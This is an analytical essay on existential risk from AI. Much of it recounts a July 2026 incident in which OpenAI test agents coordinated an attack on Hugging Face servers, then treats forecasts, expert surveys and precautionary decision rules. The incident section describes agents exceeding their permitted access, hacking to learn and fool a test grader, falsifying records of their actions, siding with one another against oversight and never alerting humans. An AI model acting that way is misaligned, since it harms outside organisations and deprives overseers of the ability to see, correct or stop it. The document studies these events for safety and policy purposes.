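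Even a developer who cared only about staying alive might accept more risk than the public would. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) concluded that it could easily be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should take bigger risks. Better safety techniques could then do harm. Suppose a developer will launch at any risk below 20%, and a new technique cuts the risk from 30% to 15%. The developer, who would otherwise have waited, now launches and exposes everyone to a 15% chance of extinction.

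## What the evidence shows about losing control of AI

Jones and Bostrom both had to assume a figure for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Evidence about real AI systems could help refine that figure, but people who have seen the same evidence disagree about whether today's systems give us reason to expect loss of control, and about whether losing control would be an existential danger. These questions are separate because a company might lose control of a system for a week, find out, switch it off and repair the damage.

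The evidence comes from incidents, capability tests and expert forecasts, which are easy to confuse. A high test score doesn't show that a model would turn against people, and an incident in which AI agents did something forbidden doesn't show that they could have overcome people's attempts to stop them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

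Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that 198 of the 898 had not been solved by any of the company's models. Agents that got stuck began looking for other ways to pass, and on 8 July one left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control.

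About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They divided up the work. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and others coordinated the attack itself. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. But the coordination was often poor. For example, one agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered.

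Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down unexpectedly. The attack faded, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, where they gained full control of a group of research computers on 19 July.

OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A security alert on 19 July led it to investigate, and a day later it connected its agents to the hack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious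 activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it.

If loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system, OpenAI did not lose control, because it shut the agents down once it understood what they were doing. But for eleven days it did not know about the attack and so could not stop it. The shutdown was also incomplete at first. Staff had reported by 23 July that everything using that family of models was off, but six days later they found another version still running.

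### What the agents were after

The first accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's data for solutions that would let them pass the test. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still called looking up solutions "a primary driver".

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's grader worked, so that they could fool it. These agents had already worked out their flags by cheating, but they had read a published description of ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting it, without the attack.

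The investigators looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An AI system sorted the reasons, and an agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting access or login details that might be useful | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

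About 60 of them seemed to be motivated mainly by the grader, and about 30 by solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting carefully and warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI also describes agents that already had the flag and carried on because of the supposed grader, so the disagreement with OpenAI is smaller than it looks. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a better score.

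The third row matters more for the argument about existential danger. It fits the instrumental convergence thesis, because many agents wanted access without a clear idea of what they would do with it. But training offers another explanation. OpenAI found that, during a training run that helped produce the main model involved, agents had increasingly probed off-limits systems and were sometimes rewarded for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original obtained it, copied it and received a high score.

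The second explanation is that the agents had picked up a bad habit, which better training might remove. If instead they worked out for themselves that access is useful, the behaviour could return whenever a capable system has a hard enough task. The incident fits both explanations, and the independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

One finding fits less well with the thesis's prediction that systems will try to stay switched on. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs, to give the others information. Most expected to fail their own tasks anyway, but at least one had a large budget left and gave in after others urged it to volunteer. This shows that self-preservation is not inevitable, but it also counts against using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, because these agents took one another's side even though they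 had separate tasks and no instructions to cooperate.

### Whether the agents knew better

The agents write out their reasoning before they act. This text may not fully explain why they act as they do, but it shows that many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the task was impossible and that other agents were attacking too, and concluded, "We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board at the height of the attack joined in.

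One exception was an agent that called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, because this would mean manipulating a person, and the agent that proposed it dropped the idea. The models had therefore learned something about which acts are wrong, but this seldom changed what they did. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human. None did, and one wrote that reporting the problem was not its task.

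The agents also worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions. They succeeded at least once in about 7% of the transcripts, though every example the investigators found was a small and obvious test. Nearly all their reasoning about this concerned the automated grader, and very little concerned hiding from people. That is reassuring about what these agents wanted, but an agent that did want to deceive its developers could use the same skills.

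### How far the incident generalises

OpenAI called the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. It later measured how often models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

This is a large improvement, but its value depends on how many agents are running. If these protections reduced the share of agents that misbehave from one in 20 to one in 2,000, a company that runs a million agents on such tasks would still have 500 misbehaving. Developers also have to train a model before they can release it with protections, and the message boards first appeared during training.

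The independent investigation has limits. The three investigators took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they covered, agreed on the questions with them and could remove confidential information. There was far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were running the same model. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. The largest gap is that they did not investigate whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances.

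Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had also broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Together these incidents are good evidence that capable agents sometimes ignore limits when they are stuck, but weak evidence that agents would seek lasting power over people, since in the best-documented cases the agents were trying to get through a test.

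### METR's time horizons

How dangerous such behaviour could become depends on what agents can do. METR's best-known measure of this is the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and works out how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the length of task at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, though the agent may finish it in ten minutes.

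*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a revised set of tasks, put the horizon at about four minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023) and about three and a half hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

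METR could only say "at least" because it was running out of hard tasks. To find the point at which an agent fails half the time, it needs plenty of tasks that the agent usually fails. It has few that take people longer than 16 hours, so it considers any estimate above that unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to add because each one requires paying experts for days of work.

Forecasts based on the trend depend heavily on its speed. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings from 16 hours. At seven months per doubling, agents would reach it in about four years. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible acceleration to four months per doubling, which would shorten this to two years and four months. Using less reliable data from outside programming and research, the same post found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen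 were 40 to 100 times shorter, though growing about as fast.

Even a time horizon of a year would not show that an AI system could overpower a civilisation. METR's tasks have a clear goal and nobody is trying to stop the agent, whereas people who noticed an attempted takeover would fight back. A 50% success rate is also poor for a long plan. If a plan has 20 steps and each works half the time, all 20 succeed about once in a million attempts. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. Reliability would therefore matter as much as task length, and METR's horizons at 80% reliability are much shorter than those at 50%.

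The measure may understate the danger because it tests agents one at a time. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents on the message board together achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. Agents can also retry a failed step if nobody notices the failure.

Time horizons are more relevant to the slow route to disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues described, because they roughly measure how much of people's work an agent could take over.

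### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the RAND Corporation examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered for this to be possible, then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. According to The Sociable, the three scenarios they considered were nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate damage to the climate.

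ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports a finding that human extinction through AI is possible but extremely difficult. The research ruled out nuclear war as a cause but found pathogens and greenhouse gases harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 820,000 alive, so extinction would also require something to hunt down or starve the survivors. Enough of certain very powerful greenhouse gases could in principle make the planet uninhabitable, but producing them would be an enormous industrial project that people would have time to notice.

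The study lists four things an AI system would need. The table compares them with the Hugging Face attack.

| Requirement | In July 2026 |
|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | The agents wanted a passing score |
| Control over important physical systems | They reached computers, not factories or weapons |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people | They mostly tried to deceive software |
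| The ability to keep going without human maintenance | They depended on computers that people owned and ran |

The agents were far from meeting these conditions. People who fear misalignment would dispute the first condition, because they argue that humans would die as a side effect of some other goal. But a side effect would have to kill everyone in every remote settlement to cause extinction, so the study still makes accidental extinction look less likely.

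The study is much less informative about other existential catastrophes. A system that needs people to run its power stations has a reason to keep them alive, but it might still take away their control over every decision. The fourth requirement therefore makes permanent disempowerment look easier to cause than extinction, at least until robots can do the maintenance. The study also doesn't estimate probabilities. "Extremely difficult" is reassuring about systems like today's, but nobody knows how difficult causing extinction would be for a system far more capable than any human.

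### Surveys of experts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That wording is close to the definition of existential catastrophe, so the answers are more useful here than estimates of extinction alone.

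Other participants estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median answer was 10%. This is odd, because loss of control is only one kind of AI catastrophe and can't be more likely than all kinds together. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even so, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

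Only about 15% of those invited took part, and skill at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants exchanged arguments for months but hardly changed their estimates.

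The superforecasters' records are a weak reason to trust the lower figure. The institute also asked participants how likely AI was to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, and AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups had greatly underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters more so. However, when the institute checked its short-term questions in 2025, it found that the more accurate participants were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest. Predicting how fast AI improves and predicting whether it will kill people appear to be different skills, and nobody can have a track record in the second yet.

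Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they roughly divided into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried participants tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. People who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so this doesn't show that the worried experts are right.

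All these surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's estimate.

### Warnings from inside the industry

OpenAI described the attack as a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on her blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning we get.

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people's actions over the next year would matter greatly. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over AI that improves itself without constraint, or over a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence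 as inevitable. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* adds that he thought models were already intelligent enough to surpass people and lacked only specialised know-how, practical connections to other systems and experiments.

Wang was writing after Levent Alpoge, an Anthropic employee, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Nobody had checked the proof when Giella reported the warning. If it is correct, it will be striking evidence of mathematical ability, but not of a wish to escape control. In Minsky's example, an AI system given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis seizes the world's computers, whereas Claude would apparently have proved it with the computers it was given. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly had tasks that no model had solved. Perhaps a system is most likely to take what it hasn't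 been given when it can't succeed otherwise.

The warning matters because Wang runs one of the efforts he is worried about, but it adds little evidence because he offered no new data. Few people dispute his central claim that people could not control a system that improves itself without constraints. They disagree about whether developers will build such a system and whether the constraints they do impose will work. Wang also used a follow-up post to praise Meta's safety record.

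### What would change people's minds

People who expect loss of control predict that agents will keep taking access nobody gave them and will get better at it, even at companies with good security. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that incidents will depend mainly on how careful a company is, and that people will have time to react as the dangers grow.

An attack by agents running with all of a company's normal safeguards would count heavily against the second view. So would agents that systematically hid their actions from human reviewers, or that moved to computers outside their developer's control and kept running after the developer tried to stop them. Outside auditors could also repeat the July test with much more capable models and a secure environment. If nearly all the agents reported that their tasks were impossible and stopped, people who expect loss of control should become less worried,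 provided the agents could not tell that the auditors were watching.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI, whose median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and 11 sceptics, whose median was 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point.

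The sceptics and the worried group disagreed much less about the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon things might go wrong and whether people would have time to adapt.

Even informative observations depend on companies noticing and reporting what their agents do. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. Without such records, a year with few reported incidents could mean that the agents behaved well or that nobody checked the right logs.

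## How to decide when the probability of catastrophe is unknown

The worried group's median estimate of existential risk from AI was 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Two people who share a moral theory can reach opposite conclusions about AI when their estimates differ this much. If nobody can show which estimate is right, how people decide without a reliable probability may matter more than their moral theory.

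### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk because she knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Someone who faces uncertainty can list the outcomes but has no good basis for assigning probabilities to them. The social theorist Jon Elster imagined asking a political scientist how likely Norway is to be a democracy in the year 3000. The political scientist could name a figure if pressed, but nobody would want to act on it.

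In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson sorts catastrophes by how much people know about them. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact with good confidence. He thinks people can't even say how the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI compares with that of other events. Experts will guess, but he expects them to admit it. He may go too far in ruling out comparisons, since even most sceptics about AI would put it well above asteroids as a threat to humanity this century.

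*Dark Speculation* (2025) describes the problem as worse than uncertainty, because nobody can list everything that frontier AI might do. This is usually called ignorance. The paper recommends that people first construct detailed disaster scenarios and analysts then assign losses and probabilities to them.

Some economists deny that uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, which others can infer from their choices. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replies in *‘We simply do not know’* that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strange noises. An inferred probability shows what someone was willing to bet, whether or not the bet was sensible. Sunstein accepts, however, that complete uncertainty is rare, and that regulators can often at least put the probability within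 a range.

### One decision under several rules

Suppose a company can either deploy a powerful AI system or hold it back. On an invented scale, deploying it scores 1 if the system is safe and -1,000 if it is catastrophic. Holding it back scores 0.

| | System is safe | System is catastrophic | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 1 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

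If p is the probability that the system is catastrophic, the expected value of deploying it is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001p

This is positive only if p is below 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is slightly above that limit, although it covers all AI until 2100 and not a single system. If the loss were 100, the limit would be about 1%, so a sceptic would deploy the system and a worried person would hold it back.

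To use this rule, the company needs a best guess for p. It can't get one by giving every possibility the same probability, because the answer depends on how many possibilities it lists, as with Grossi's figures. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Hansson, who proposed the right not to be put at risk, uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating decisions like this as if the odds were known, as they are in a casino.

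The company can apply maximin without guessing the probability of catastrophe. It chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here is holding back. Under minimax regret, it chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much better it could have done in a given situation. Holding back a safe system misses a gain of 1, while deploying a catastrophic one loses 1,000 that the company could have kept, so it again holds back. Both rules lead to this choice even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a trillion.

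Maximin and minimax regret give different answers when the possible gain is large. If deploying the system could gain 1,000 or lose 1, maximin favours holding it back and minimax regret favours deploying it. They can also give different answers about whether to try a remedy. Hansson imagined a dying lake that iron acetate might save, though it would harm the animals that drink from it. The lake might also recover by itself or die whatever people do. If losing the lake counts as −12 and harming the animals as −5, the worst result is −17 for adding iron and −12 for doing nothing, so maximin favours doing nothing. The largest regret is 5 for adding iron and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson thought maximin gave the more precautionary answer, but others prefer minimax regret because it counts the benefits people forgo.

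A less extreme rule is to estimate a range of probabilities and choose the option whose lowest expected value across that range is highest. If p lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected value of deploying the system is between about 0.9 and −9, so the company should hold it back. If p is at most 1 in 2,000, the expected value is at least 0.5, so the company should deploy it. Under this rule, unlike maximin, evidence of safety can change the decision. People who disagree about a single figure may also find it easier to agree on a range.

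Waiting is often an option too. Suppose p is 1 in 2,000, and a year's research would reduce the gain by a tenth but show for certain whether the system is safe. The company could then expect a gain of about 0.9 by waiting, compared with 0.5 by deploying now. Waiting is therefore better even for a company that would otherwise deploy the system, because it can usually still deploy after a delay but can't undo a catastrophe. In reality a year's research might reveal very little, and the company would then have lost part of the gain for little benefit.

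### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but only for special circumstances. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into what he called the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. In his example, one option gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the other gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50. Gardiner would apply maximin when:

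1. nobody has reliable probabilities;
2. the people deciding care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the threats are realistic.

AI roughly meets the first condition, and it clearly meets the third if the fourth holds. The second, which resembles Jonas's claim that people can live without the greatest good, is the hardest to judge. It may be true of a healthy person in a rich country, but it isn't true of someone with a fatal illness who hopes that AI will find a cure.

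Sunstein objects that the second condition makes the principle almost trivial, because everyone would pay a dollar to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe. Without that condition, maximin can be ruinous, because a society that faces many uncertain catastrophes might spend everything on eliminating the first and have nothing left for an extremely bad hazard with a 90% chance of happening. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people give up by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions without knowing the probabilities. He concludes that strong measures against a genuine danger of catastrophe, including one from AI, are reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

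*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that missing probabilities are a weaker basis for the precautionary principle than the idea that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when their probabilities are known. If that is right, better forecasts of AI risk would not remove the case for precaution.

However, extra concern for catastrophe is difficult to turn into a consistent rule. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Yet people often make such trade-offs with their own lives, for example when they cross a road to pick up a $10 note.

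### A catastrophe on each side

So far, holding back has been perfectly safe. Now suppose there might be an engineered plague that would destroy humanity unless the AI system stopped it. For simplicity, assume the system can't cause a catastrophe if the plague occurs.

| | Safe system, no plague | Catastrophic system | Safe system, plague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 1 | −1,000 | 1 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |

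Both options now have a worst outcome of −1,000, so maximin can't decide between them. Minimax regret favours deploying the system, but only because the largest regrets are 1,000 and 1,001, and nobody should risk humanity over such a small difference between invented numbers. Expected value favours deploying it if the chance of an AI catastrophe is less than about 0.1 percentage points above the chance of the plague. Someone who can't estimate either probability may still be able to tell which is clearly larger, and that would often be enough to decide.

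Sunstein based his best-known criticism of precaution on cases with dangers on both sides. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he considered a strong version of the principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He argued that because every option carries some such risk, the principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. It seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and neglect others. A campaigner for a ban on AI may picture a machine takeover and forget the patients who would die waiting for a cure, while an investor may do the reverse.

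Defenders reply that few people hold this version. Most versions apply only to serious harm, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel points to asbestos and other cases in which long delays caused lasting damage. When he examined alleged cases of excessive precaution, he found that governments had often imposed no regulation or only a mild one, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. This is good evidence that regulators tend to act too late on environmental and health hazards. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a long halt to frontier AI could cost far more than a warning label.

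Another possible reply is Grant and Quiggin's argument, quoted in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis based only on known risks underestimates the dangers of the less familiar option. People know more about life without superintelligence than with it, so the argument favours holding back. But new technologies also bring pleasant surprises, and it isn't obvious that unpleasant ones will be more common with AI.

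Weak versions of the principle avoid Sunstein's charge. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to this, though he grants that it is useful against people who demand proof. Steel replies that industries and governments have often used the lack of proof as an excuse for delay, so following the rule would change their decisions.

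### Which disasters count

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson parodied the principle that the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies a remedy. In his parody, God might severely punish people who choose their beliefs to avoid future harm instead of following the evidence. Believing in the principle could then lead to catastrophe, so the principle would tell its believers to give it up. Anyone who can imagine a suitable catastrophe could use the same reasoning to justify banning AI, making it compulsory, or almost anything else. The problem resembles Pascal's mugging, except that nobody has to estimate a probability.

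Supporters of the precautionary principle usually exclude far-fetched disasters. Hopster reports that scholars of the principle seem to agree on this, though on little else. The philosopher David Resnik would test whether a threat is plausible by asking, for example, whether it fits with established knowledge and resembles things that have already happened. He doesn't think a plausible threat has to be probable.

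By this standard, catastrophe from AI is much more plausible than Manson's vengeful God. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents sometimes take access nobody gave them, and several governments and companies are trying to build much more capable systems. Critics can reply that a realistic first step doesn't make every later step realistic, and the RAND study found that extinction would require several further conditions. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, concludes that the precautionary principle could in theory apply to the threat because the scientific debate is unsettled. Sceptics would say that this debate is itself about whether the threat is realistic.

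Steel formulates the precautionary principle to exclude bad remedies as well as silly threats. Each version of the principle specifies a harm, a level of evidence, and a precaution to take when the evidence reaches that level. Steel requires these to be proportionate to one another, which means they must meet standards of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version must not recommend a precaution that it would also forbid. Efficiency means that people should take the least costly precaution that passes this test.

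Suppose a rule forbids releasing any model that could conceivably contribute to human extinction. The rule fails the test of consistency because withholding the model could also conceivably contribute to extinction, by leaving people defenceless against a plague. Requiring better evidence, such as a test in which the model evades its controls, could repair the rule, as long as the evidence for the plague does not reach the same standard. Another option is to change the precaution, for instance to a three-month delay for further tests. If the delay and a permanent ban would protect people equally well, efficiency favours the delay.

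This is the most useful answer to Sunstein, because it makes people check what their precautions would do. But it doesn't decide the hardest cases. If equally good evidence suggested that both releasing and withholding a model could be disastrous, there might be no consistent version of the precautionary principle to apply until somebody found a third option or better evidence.

### Making developers prove safety

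About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 and wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle than the Rio Declaration's. It says that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. Under this rule, an AI company would have to show that a model was safe before using it, and a regulator could stop the model without first showing that it was dangerous.

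The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the proponent only has to meet some agreed standard of proof. Critics sometimes take the requirement to mean proof beyond all doubt, which would stop nearly everything. Drug companies already meet such a standard when they run trials before selling a medicine, though the trials don't prove that the drug will never hurt anyone.

An AI developer might submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several kinds of argument in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer could argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that its controls would stop the model from causing one, or that the model can be trusted even though it is able to cause one. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops being valid as models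 become more capable.

When a safety rule applies matters as much as the standard it sets. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only before public release would have come too late to prevent the attack. To apply in time, the rule would have had to require OpenAI to show before the test that the agents couldn't reach the internet and that staff would notice if the agents began working together.

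The burden of proof also affects what people find out. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker has a reason not to look for problems. A company that has to prove safety must look for them, but it also has a reason to choose tests that its model will pass, so outsiders need to set or check the tests. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri suggests sharing the burden. Those who want to restrict an activity would first give some evidence of serious harm, and its proponents would provide information about the activity to get approval.

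Proving that a disaster is very unlikely takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, testers need about 3,000 tasks without a failure, and to show that it fails less than once in a million, they need about three million. Even this assumes that the tasks resemble real use and the model behaves the same way when it can tell it is being tested. Regulators must therefore decide whether they would rather risk delaying a safe model or approving a dangerous one. If a dangerous model could end humanity, it makes sense to accept many more delays to safe ones, though not an unlimited number.

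### Risk limits for nuclear plants and for AI

Nuclear regulators express the standard of proof in numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation and one large early release of radiation per 100,000 years. Engineers estimate these frequencies by tracing how an accident could develop. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the main and backup pumps each fail one time in 100, all three happen together about once in ten million years.

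This multiplication works only if the failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Still, engineers can check their estimates against a record. At a rate of one per 10,000 reactor-years, the world's roughly 20,000 reactor-years should have produced about two core accidents, but at least five power reactors have had one. That suggests the benchmark is demanding but somewhat realistic.

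AI developers have no such record for catastrophes. Their safeguards may also fail together, for example when one AI system monitors another and shares its weaknesses, or when agents take one another's side, as they did in July 2026. Unlike a pump with a backup, an AI agent might also look for a way around its monitor.

The right limit is also unclear. Britain's nuclear regulator uses 1 in 100,000 a year as its basic safety level for accidents at a site that kill at least 100 people. A limit on human extinction that allowed the same number of expected deaths would be about 1 in 8 trillion a year. Nobody could show that an AI system met it, because the chance of a mistake in the calculation would be far larger than the limit itself.

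A less extreme proposal would be to limit the risk AI adds to the level of risk from asteroids. Ord's estimate for asteroids is about 1 in a million over a century. His estimate for AI over the same period, 1 in 10, is about 100,000 times as high, and even the sceptics' 0.12% by 2100 is over 1,000 times as high. Someone who thinks AI will save many lives could fairly object that asteroids bring no benefits, so people have no reason to accept any risk from them. Nuclear limits are easier to insist on because there are other ways to generate electricity.

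In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a very powerful system. He named it after Arthur Compton, who reportedly would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Physicists could check that danger against known laws, but no comparable laws describe how AI systems behave, so nobody could confirm a Compton constant that a company published.

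In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable and use this to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require particular safeguards. Decisions would then depend mainly on whether a model had reached a threshold, since testers can measure a model's abilities more reliably than they can estimate its chance of causing a catastrophe. They thought regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable, because a company that sets its own limit also decides how much danger everyone else must bear.

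## Whether voluntary principles and company policies restrain developers

AI companies choose most of the capability thresholds that now apply to frontier models, and they can change them. Such limits hold only if ethics can constrain a technology without legal force. If it can, companies could respond to a new danger much faster than a legislature would. Otherwise, companies are most likely to break a promise to stop when they have the most to lose by keeping it.

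### Restraint without law

Suppose a manager asks an engineer to skip a safety test so the company can release a model before a rival does. The engineer could cite the company's published principles or her profession's code of ethics. An ethics board might overrule the manager. If the story reached the newspapers, the company could lose customers and find it harder to hire. These checks don't require a court, but each depends on someone being willing to act.

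A safety framework relies less on individual courage because an AI company states in advance which model capabilities would be dangerous, how it will test for them and which safeguards it will then require. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. A company can more easily be strict before it has a finished model to sell, but it can also raise a threshold it set itself.

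Employees and investors can defeat a board that has the formal right to decide, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board, which had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had accused him of a lack of candour, not of building something dangerous, so this wasn't a clean test of whether a board can stop a risky project.

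### Agreement on principles

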